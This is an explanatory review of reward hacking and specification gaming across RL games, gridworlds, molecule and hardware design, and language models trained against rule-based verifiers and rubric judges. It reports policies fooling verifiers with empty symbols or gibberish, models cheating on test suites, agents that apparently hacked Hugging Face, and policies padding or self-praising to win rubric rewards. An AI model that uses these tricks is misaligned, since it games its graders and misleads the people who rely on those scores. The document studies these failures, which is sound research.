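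A simpler restriction may be enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that hiding everything on the screen except the objects also reduces the Pong shortcut, without a full list of concepts. According to the paper, extracting too much information encourages shortcuts, while compressing too much may discard details the task requires. Tien and colleagues encountered both problems when they changed the inputs to a reward.

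### Flawed rewards and underconstrained environments

Whether restricting the agent is the right remedy depends partly on what caused the failure. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two overlapping kinds of failure. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the agent can score well within the rules without achieving the goal. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is underconstrained, so a bug or missing rule lets the agent earn the reward without meeting the intended challenge. Designers usually have to change the reward in the first case and the environment in the second.

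Experiments with StarCraft II, a strategy game, produced both failures. Researchers trained teams of agents to win small battles. In one version, they rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. The game's rules allowed this, and the flaw was in the reward.

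In another version, the researchers did not add such intermediate rewards. The agents' scores rose, which looked like progress, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. Winning was a sound objective, but the environment let the agents achieve it without fighting. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving instead, the same exploit would have counted as a flaw in the reward. Whether a flaw is attributed to the reward or the environment therefore depends partly on how the designer chooses to repair it.

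OpenAI researchers used both repairs in a game of hide-and-seek. The playing area originally had no edges, and the hiders learned to run away forever while carrying a wall to block the seekers' view. The researchers added a penalty for leaving the area and enclosed it, which stopped the hiders from running away. Later, the seekers learned to ride on boxes to reach the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the enclosing walls. These later exploits relied on faults in the simulated physics.

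A restriction may also prevent an exploit that nobody knows about. Simulations of walking robots often end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, mainly to save time and make learning easier. One team removed this rule while searching for varied ways of walking. The robot fell over at once and learned to slide forward on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Removing a restriction in a simulator is an easy way to find out what it was preventing.

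A boundary outside the model constrains an agent only while someone enforces it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an example in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### A limit on known exploits

When an expert knows every exploit in advance, a restriction can come with a guarantee. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small environment where this is possible. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four of the cells. It can carry one piece of dirt at a time and should take each piece to a bin. The true reward counts deliveries. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can therefore raise the proxy reward without making a delivery, by covering dirt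 with a rug or picking it up and keeping it.

Osei defines a cost that counts each covered piece, plus any piece that the robot still holds at the end. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view must have been covered, delivered or kept, so

- gain in proxy score = deliveries + cost

The cost therefore equals the gap between the proxy and the true reward. If a hard constraint keeps the cost at or below K, the robot makes at least as many deliveries as its proxy gain minus K. This holds in every episode, not just on average.

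The simplest constraint of this kind would be to remove the robot's ability to cover dirt. Since the robot can hold only one piece, its cost could then never exceed 1. It would have to deliver at least three pieces to clear all four cells from the sensor's view. The sensor would be as easy to fool as before, but a robot that maximized its sensor score would do most of the cleaning. This limit on cost does not make the robot competent, because a robot that never moves also satisfies it, with no proxy gain, no deliveries and no cost.

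Osei derived the hard limit but did not train an agent under it. The experiment instead used a penalty of 2 points per unit of cost. Covering a piece of dirt gained only 1 point from the sensor, so it became a net loss.

| Result after training | Proxy only | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |

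The sensor could not distinguish the two agents, although only one had cleaned anything. But the penalised agent also trained for longer (800 episodes instead of 500), and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each batch of its training data. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the agent without a penalty. This suggests that the penalty alone was not enough. The penalty removed the gain from covering dirt, but a delivery requires a long chain of correct steps, which the agent was unlikely to discover by chance. Training an agent with demonstrations but no penalty would have shown how much each contributed.

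The paper also contains some errors. It says the penalised agent abandoned no dirt, but gives that agent a cost of 1, which means it was still holding a piece at the end. It also reports proxy gains of 2 and 3 for the two agents, although both started from the same grid and finished with the same sensor score. These errors don't affect the proof, but they are a reason not to rely much on the experiment, which used only one layout.

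The proof depends on the grid being simple. Only a few things can happen to each piece of dirt, and the cost covers every one that fools the sensor. Osei does not say which other environments allow such a complete list. In the hide-and-seek game, the designers could not have written one, because they learned about some exploits only by watching the agents use them.

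## Structured predictors in molecule, protein and hardware design

Osei could list every way to fool the sensor because the grid was tiny, but nobody can do this for a learned model that predicts a drug's potency or a robot's speed, because its errors are unknown until a search or test finds them. Chemists and engineers use such models to search for new designs, so their work tests built-in structure against strong optimisers on objectives with real uses.

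### Searching a learned predictor

An engineer who designs with a surrogate trains it on past designs, searches for designs that it scores highly, and then builds the winners. The search is often gradient ascent, which starts from a known design x and repeats

- new x = x + η × (slope of the predicted score at x)

where η sets the step size. In the offline version, no test result can correct the surrogate along the way.

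*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) explains why the search finds the surrogate's errors. Designs that work at all often occupy a thin region of a huge design space, and the training data come from there. Gradient ascent leaves that region for designs that the surrogate overrates.

One task in a comparison by Qian and colleagues is to choose 60 numbers that define the body of Ant, a simulated walking robot. Gradient ascent produced 128 bodies, and the best scored 0.273 in the simulator, compared with 0.565 for the best body in the original data.

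### A disputed case in drug design

Renz and colleagues (*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*) looked for the same failure in programs that generate molecules. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, 2022) repeated the experiment and disputed Renz and colleagues' interpretation.

The data came from tests of molecules against three proteins, with 667 to 842 molecules per protein, of which only 40 to 140 were active. For each protein, Renz and colleagues split the molecules into two halves and trained three random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees to estimate whether a molecule is active. The guiding model, whose score steered the search, was trained on one half. The model control was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the data control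 was trained on the other half. If the guiding model's high scores reflected real activity, the two controls should largely have given high scores to the same molecules. Instead, the guiding score climbed during the search while the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one model and its data.

Langevin's team checked whether the models agreed before any search. They kept a tenth of the molecules out of all three training sets and added close chemical relatives of these to get enough high scores. On the molecules that the guiding model scored highest, its score and the data control's already differed by about 0.3 on average. For the protein EGFR, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the guiding model scored below 0.2 with the data control. This disagreement was large enough to account for the gap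 that appeared during the search. When the team built two tasks on which the models agreed better from the start, the failure did not appear.

On this reading, the problem is closer to the random error that Gao and colleagues described than to a search that reaches strange inputs. However, Langevin and colleagues concede that the search may also exploit biases, and that the generated molecules tend to be unstable, hard to make or full of very uncommon fragments. All the scores also came from learned models, so two models could agree about a molecule and both be wrong, and only a laboratory test would reveal the error.

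Chemists' usual checks on molecule generators can miss such problems. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the Renz paper, describes AddCarbon, a deliberately useless generator that makes minimal edits to known molecules. AddCarbon beat all but one baseline on a standard measure of realism, and its molecules counted as new because the novelty check excluded only exact copies.

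### Caution without domain knowledge

Conservative objective models (COMs), which Trabucco and colleagues propose, reduce a surrogate's overestimates without using domain knowledge. During training, the method repeatedly runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, starting from recorded designs. It then lowers the surrogate's predictions for the resulting designs and raises them for the recorded ones, while still fitting the measured values. Under certain assumptions, weighting this adjustment heavily enough ensures that the surrogate does not, on average, overestimate the designs that the search finds.

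In Qian's comparison, this raised the best score on the Ant task from 0.273 to 0.916. The designs also stayed good as the search took more steps, while plain gradient ascent was less stable.

A conservative penalty can lower scores when the plain surrogate already guides the search toward good designs. On a superconductor design task, COMs scored 0.460 and plain gradient ascent scored 0.510. On TF-Bind-8, where the aim is to design a short DNA sequence that binds strongly to a protein, the scores were 0.953 and 0.969. These differences are not large compared with the variation between runs, but they show that a generic penalty can hold back good designs along with bad ones.

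### Predictors that split the objective

A functional graphical model lets a search combine good settings from different designs, provided that the surrogate has the right groups of interacting variables. Kuba, Abbeel and Levine (2024), in *Cliqueformer*, prove that data alone cannot always identify these groups, because they depend on the coordinates that describe a design. Suppose that quality is

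- y = exp((z₁ + z₂)/√2)

The effect of z₁ on quality depends on z₂, so the two interact. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a new variable, v₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Quality becomes exp(v₁), which depends on only one variable and so has no interactions. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, so are the rotated ones, and the distribution of the data gives no reason to prefer either description. This weakens the earlier method of looking for interactions among learned, normally distributed variables.

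Cliqueformer therefore fixes the number and size of the groups in advance and learns a description of the designs that fits these groups. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, turns each design into a list of numbers and divides the list into overlapping groups. A small network scores each group, and the prediction is the average of these scores. After the search has improved the list, another transformer turns it back into a design.

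Two further features keep the search close to the training data. Training pushes the values in each group towards a standard normal distribution, so that the data cover each group broadly. Each search step also shrinks the values slightly towards zero, where that distribution is densest.

The table compares Cliqueformer with three alternatives. A score of 1 matches the best design in the training data, and each figure averages the ten best of 1,000 designs over five runs.

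| Task | Source of the final score | Gradient ascent | COMs | Transformer without groups | Cliqueformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 11 variables | Known formula | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Synthetic, 61 variables | Known formula | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.43 |
| TF-Bind-8 | Complete dataset | 0.99 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 1.58 |
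| DNA activity, HepG2 cells | Learned model | 2.16 | 1.20 | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| DNA activity, K562 cells | Learned model | 2.11 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 3.15 |

Cliqueformer kept its score as the number of variables grew on the synthetic tasks, which are built to contain the group structure. In the largest version, 68% of its designs were valid, compared with 7% for COMs and none for gradient ascent. But MatchOpt scored 0.74 on that task, higher than Cliqueformer, without using groups.

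Kuba and colleagues isolated the effect of the groups more cleanly in further experiments on Superconductor and TF-Bind-8, varying the number of groups while keeping the length of the list roughly constant. An intermediate number of groups did better than too many groups or a single group, which removes the structure but leaves the rest of the system in place. On Superconductor, four groups of 21 numbers scored 1.43, while 40 groups of three scored 0.99, hardly better than the transformer without groups. Removing the term that spreads out each group's values lowered the score to 0.92. This fits the theory, in which splitting the objective helps only if the data cover each group well.

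Kuba and colleagues report the better grouping as a setting that greatly improved the results, and it did not come from the physics of superconductors. An engineer who cannot test new designs would have no such results to consult. The experiments show that the right structure is valuable, but not that an expert would have chosen it.

### Benchmarks with learned judges

For Superconductor, Kuba's team trained an evaluation model on the full dataset and used its predictions both as training labels for every method and as final scores. A score of 1.43 therefore means that Cliqueformer found designs that the evaluation model rates highly, but it doesn't show that anyone made a better superconductor. If the evaluation model overrates unusual designs, a method that searches more widely gets a higher score for finding them.

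Cliqueformer's two largest gains over the plain transformer on the practical tasks, 0.47 and 0.55, were on tasks scored by learned models. On TF-Bind-8, where the researchers could look up the true score of every possible sequence, the gain was 0.10, and an older method without groups tied with Cliqueformer.

Another weakness of the protein task in Trabucco's study is that it barely distinguishes most of the methods tested. The task is to design a protein that glows brightly, as scored by a learned model, and eight of the ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865. The robot tasks are more informative because a simulator computes how each body performs, although simulators can also have exploitable faults.

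### What accuracy along the path can achieve

Qian's comparison covers 25 methods on five tasks: two robot bodies, superconductors and two DNA problems. The functional graphical model method, which learns its groups from data, had an average rank of 14.2, behind plain gradient ascent at 12.0 and COMs at 10.3. It scored 0.923 on Ant, far above gradient ascent, but 0.811 on TF-Bind-8, far below it. The comparison did not include Cliqueformer.

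A new method called UGTL, which uses no expert knowledge of the domain, had the best average rank, 3.1. It links recorded designs into paths. Each step goes to a similar design that scores near or above the best so far, preferably in the direction that a set of surrogates predicts will improve the score. A generative model then learns to continue such paths towards higher scores. UGTL led by doing well on every task rather than by winning any by a wide margin. On superconductors it scored 0.535, and the runner-up, a cautious form of gradient ascent, scored 0.514.

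UGTL assumes that a surrogate needs to be accurate only on the candidates that the search evaluates. Qian and colleagues prove a lower bound on how good the search's result will be under this condition. Suppose an algorithm picks ten items one at a time, always taking the one that seems to add most, and that adding an item never makes the set worse but helps less as the set grows. With exact values, the algorithm achieves at least 65% of the best possible result. By their formula, this guarantee falls to 59% if every value the algorithm checks is within 1% of the truth, and to 30% if every value is within 10%.

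A similar result holds for gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function. One part of the error bound shrinks with more search steps. The other part equals the largest error in the slope along the path times the width of the search space, and more steps do not remove it.

An engineer cannot check these conditions in advance because nobody has measured the designs along the path. So Qian and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for UGTL, not as proof that it works.

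Qian and colleagues also review a result in which extra structure in the data makes a guarantee possible. In the maximum coverage problem, one chooses a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. For example, a city might choose sites for its ambulance stations to reach the most households. If past data include only the number of households each combination of stations reached, no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best result from a reasonable amount of data. If the data also show which households each combination reached, an algorithm can, under some assumptions about how the data arose. Qian and colleagues consider this of limited use because data often contain only the totals. But an expert who knows how the total arises could tell people what else to record, which seems a more dependable contribution than guessing the groups.

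### Keeping molecules near the data

A drug search usually uses several predictors, each with its own training data. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) presents DyRAMO, a system designed for this situation. The researchers looked for molecules that block EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, and that resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes.

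DyRAMO uses a predictor's output only for molecules that resemble something in that predictor's training data. To measure the similarity of two molecules, it counts the small arrangements of atoms they share and divides by the total number of distinct arrangements in the pair. If two molecules have 40 arrangements each and share 30, their similarity is 30/50 = 0.6. A candidate molecule gets zero reward unless it is similar enough to the training data of all three predictors.

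Strict limits may leave no acceptable molecules, while loose ones let the search exploit errors in the predictors. DyRAMO therefore runs the whole search 40 times with different limits, looking for the best balance between strictness and predicted quality. It selected minimum similarities of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. The predicted properties rose with or without limits, but the molecules found without them looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. The search with limits produced molecules with quinazoline, a structure typical of those drugs.

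As a check, the researchers removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' data, and the search still produced one of them, gefitinib. This is better evidence than another predicted score, since gefitinib works in patients. However, a rule that favours resemblance to known compounds makes rediscovering a known type of drug more likely. The program generating the molecules had also learned from 224,153 compounds in a public database, which may have included gefitinib or similar compounds.

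The limits are closer to the conservative approach of COMs than to expert knowledge, although chemistry determines how DyRAMO measures similarity and users can decide which prediction most needs to be reliable. Their main weakness is that they assume similar molecules behave alike. Yoshizawa and colleagues warn that this can fail at activity cliffs, where a small change in structure causes a large change in effect. Most of the limits DyRAMO found were also low when they increased the number of properties to 13.

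### Chemical rules

Chemists can write down many signs of a bad molecule. *Deep learning for molecular design* (2019) reports that an early generator proposed molecules with reactive groups that would quickly break apart in the body, and that better reward functions have since greatly reduced such problems. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends putting basic constraints into the reward, such as chemical validity, permitted property ranges and filters against undesirable fragments.

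Stronger restrictions can help the search as well. *Molecular Design in Synthetically Accessible Chemical Space via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares REACTOR, which searches among molecules that chemists should be able to make, with MolDQN. *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that MolDQN also builds in chemical knowledge, but to keep molecules chemically valid, which is a weaker requirement. As the number of objectives rose from two to four, REACTOR's success rate declined gradually, while MolDQN's collapsed. The comparison does not measure gaming, because some of the objectives were learned predictions and success meant satisfying the predictors.

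A chemical rule can itself be another surrogate. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) tests several ways to steer a search towards molecules that chemists can make. One adds SCScore, a measure of how complex a molecule is to make, to the objective. SCScore is a neural network trained on records of past reactions, so a search could exploit its errors too. Using such a measure only to filter the finished molecules reduces this risk, because the search never optimises against it.

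Rules also exclude only the faults they describe. Yoshizawa's team displayed molecules from the search without similarity limits that had all passed two chemical filters, one for typical drug properties and one for uncommon molecular patterns, but were still very different from known EGFR drugs. A molecule can be stable, ordinary and easy to make without having any effect on EGFR. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems in which language models design molecules, still lists exploitation of the evaluator as an open problem.

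Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest physical simulation for molecules that are too different from the data, because it does not depend on resemblance to past examples. One method they mention is docking, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. But *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* warns that a generator can raise a molecule's docking score by adding long, flexible chains, which touch more of the protein but make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes. The paper recommends checking the results with a different kind of simulation and retraining on laboratory measurements.

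## Language models rewarded by written rules and rubrics

A computer can check a language model's solution to a mathematics problem almost instantly if the answer is known, so developers can reward correct answers without training a reward model. Medical advice and essays have no single correct answer, so developers increasingly have a second language model grade them using a written rubric. In both cases, people write down what they want, and a program or model decides whether each output meets it.

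### Two ways to check an answer

A verifier for mathematics compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer and usually returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A rule-based verifier is a program that finds the final answer in a prescribed place, such as a box at the end of the solution, and applies hand-written rules to check whether it equals the reference. The simplest ones compare the two answers character by character, while better ones parse the formulas and can recognise some that are equal but look different. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads both answers, and sometimes the question, and judges whether they agree. It is called generative if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and discriminative if it gives only the verdict.

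*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets, using GPT-4o's judgements as the correct labels. It tested three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers each verifier accepted were correct, but on average the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on a particularly difficult dataset. The rules can reject a correct answer over a difference that a person would hardly notice, such as "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes". The verifiers also accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, because these models solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to compare.

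These false negatives can teach the policy the wrong lesson. Most of the studies in this section train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each question and training favours the ones that score above average. Each answer's advantage is

- (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct but the verifier rejects one of them. The three accepted answers each have an advantage of about 2.1, and the rejected one has −0.5, the same as the wrong answers. Training then makes a correct solution less likely, which slows learning but gives the policy no easy way to earn undeserved reward. Accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to repeat whatever made the verifier accept it.

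### Learned verifiers during training

Huang and colleagues next trained policies with a hybrid verifier, in which a program checks every answer and a small language model rechecks those the program rejects. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the program alone averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. When they added an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model to the verifier, the average rose to 57.3.

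They then fine-tuned the small model to make it a better verifier. On answers that the program had rejected, the model's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier peaked at an average of only 55.6. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward surged while GPT-4o's grades for its answers fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. The verifier often accepted a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long stretch of meaningless text, and the policy had learned to produce such answers.

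Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of verifiers. The off-the-shelf model accepted empty symbols as correct answers 23.6% of the time, not much less often than the fine-tuned version (29.5%). The researchers suspect that the off-the-shelf model had caused no trouble in training because their policy was too weak to exploit it. Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool, but one trick fooled a 32-billion-parameter model 16.6% of the time and never fooled the 14-billion or 72-billion versions.

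A discriminative verifier with 3 billion parameters did much better. None of the main tricks fooled it more than 1.1% of the time, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. One likely reason is that the policy can influence a generative verifier's written reasoning, for example by opening an answer with a claim that it is correct. Restricting the verifier's output prevented this without using any knowledge of mathematics.

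### DeepSeek's choice of rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rules to reward reasoning in its model R1 because it had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have required more computation and complicated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. For programming problems, a correct answer meant code that passed a set of tests. With these rewards, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

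Neither reward depended on which language the model reasoned in, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. For R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Simple rules could not grade R1's responses to general requests, so its developers also trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them might lead to reward hacking. They name writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

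Models can also game rules that check only part of a task. Test suites, for example, are rule-based verifiers for code, and models in *ImpossibleBench* passed such tests by cheating. A mathematics verifier with a reference answer is harder to exploit because the model usually has to produce that answer. But the model could still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a reward for the final answer would not penalise.

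### Answers that rules cannot compare

In 2026, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues showed in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* how harmful false negatives can be. They built the Principia Collection, a dataset of 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Such answers can be written in many equivalent forms. In one example, math-verify, a widely used rule-based verifier, failed to match −4ni with −4in because the symbols were ordered and formatted differently.

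The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of three verifiers, once on this dataset and once on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers or simple expressions. The table gives average scores across several mathematics and science benchmarks. The model averaged 13.3 before training.

| Verifier used in training | Simple answers (DeepScaleR) | Complex answers (Principia) |
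|---|---|---|
| Rules (math-verify) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small fine-tuned model (general-verifier) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Strong general model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference when the answers were simple. When they were complex, most of the training with the rules was wasted, and training with the small verifier left the model worse than before. Training with the strong verifier produced the best model.

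GPT-OSS-120B may have had an unfair advantage because it also produced the reference answers, by majority vote over eight attempts. But the benefit extended to competition problems with numerical answers written by people. On the 2024 competition used for R1-Zero, the model trained on complex answers scored 22.7 with the strong verifier and 5.5 with the rules.

Aggarwal and colleagues also asked people to judge answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. On the 168 pairs where the annotators agreed with each other, they chose o3's verdict 94% of the time. The sample included only disagreements, so this does not show that math-verify is usually wrong. On the same pairs, the small fine-tuned verifier matched the human verdict 83% of the time, yet training with it produced the worst model. Huang and colleagues had found that one type of trick fooled this verifier 28.5% of the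 time, so gaming could explain the result, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not test for it.

These findings limit DeepSeek's argument without refuting it. Rules work well when answers are easy to compare, but a strong model can accept correct answers that no programmer anticipated. The model also only has to compare an answer with a reference, instead of estimating quality unaided. Open-ended questions have no reference answer, so a rubric has to take its place.

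### How a rubric becomes a reward

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) sorts rubric-based training methods by how they set and update the criteria. Some apply one fixed list of principles to every request. Others write a separate rubric for each request, and some revise the criteria as the policy changes. Usually, a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion and combines the judgments into a score.

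Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula with positive weights for desirable properties and negative weights for undesirable ones:

- reward = (weight of desirable properties present + weight of undesirable properties absent) / total weight

The signs of the weights do not count in these sums, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about using ibuprofen for a headache, and the rubric has three criteria:

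- The response warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (+5).
- It advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen (+3).
- It recommends a dose of ibuprofen (−2).

A response that gives only the warning gets a score of (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Adding a sentence about asking a pharmacist raises the score to 1. If the response then claims that anyone can safely stop taking warfarin for a few days, the score remains 1, because no criterion covers this dangerous falsehood. A careless judge might also read "be careful" as advice to see a doctor and wrongly award the 3 points.

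### Separating judge errors from rubric errors

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to measure these two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) supplied the reward in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three more capable models from different companies graded the results but played no part in training.

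The researchers looked for judge errors by comparing the training judge's decisions with the panel's on the same responses and criteria. They looked for flaws in the rubric by asking the panel to compare responses from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

Every 25 training iterations, they identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is

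- weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and all three panel models reject criteria worth 65 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
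| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 percentage points.

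The rate can rise even without more gaming, because a policy that stops improving earns fewer genuine new credits, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the total. But other evidence also indicates that the policy trained with the weak judge got worse. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end.

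Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge credited a claim or explanation that the response did not contain.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The response covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the required claim.

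The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent some errors in the first group, but it would not help a judge that credits claims the response never made.

Because running the panel throughout training is expensive, the researchers also looked for a warning sign that didn't require it. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to write those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The weak judge's own reward gave no warning, because it was still near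 its maximum when training ended.

### Why rubrics reward padding

Even with a strong judge, training in the medical run produced responses that did better under the rubric but worse without it. Panel models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of questions, but the same models judging without the rubric preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

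The cause is probably what the criteria reward. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Another 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. The formula allows negative weights, but every weight in these datasets was positive. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

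If every criterion rewards the presence of content, the rubric acts as a monotone model, since adding text can raise the score but should never lower it. If an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5% of the reward, it raises the expected reward by 0.005 without any penalty, even if it bores or misleads the reader. A policy trained on this reward should therefore keep adding sentences. Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

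Better-balanced rubrics are hard to write. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but an answer can be wrong, vague or irrelevant in more ways than anyone can list. The expert could add a general criterion such as "contains no false claims", but the judge would then have to check every claim. A length penalty would discourage padding directly, although it would also discourage useful detail.

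It is also uncertain how much worse the trained model was. The policy trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench but lost in the comparisons without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of rubrics that gives 76% of its weight to the presence of content, so it may share the training rubrics' bias. But the judges in the comparisons without a rubric were language models too. They agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but this agreement was measured on individual criteria, not whole responses.

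### Planting a bias in the judge

Natural judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known bias. In their environment, called CHERRL, the reward is

- the ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature

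The researchers tested four features: particular words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. They added each feature in a separate run on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. They also recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the policy began optimizing for the bonus instead of quality.

Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs, beginning anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the difference in timing, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps of each run, before any gaming. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following dataset, gaming began earlier when the ratio was higher:

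| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A certain format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The HealthBench runs followed the same order. One explanation is that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces both together, so the policy soon produces the feature often enough to learn from the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this. In the two runs without gaming, the feature may have appeared too rarely for the policy to learn from the bonus.

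The policy's ability to produce a feature affected how quickly that feature spread once gaming had begun. In most runs the feature spread rapidly, but the format spread more slowly. When the researchers prompted the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Lack of ability would probably slow a stronger policy less.

The bonus for self-praise did the most harm. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the ordinary judge raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. The task and rubric were the same in both runs, so the harm came from the judge's bias. The size of the effect is less informative, because a bonus of 0.5 for a single feature may be much larger than any natural bias.

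### Dropping criteria at random

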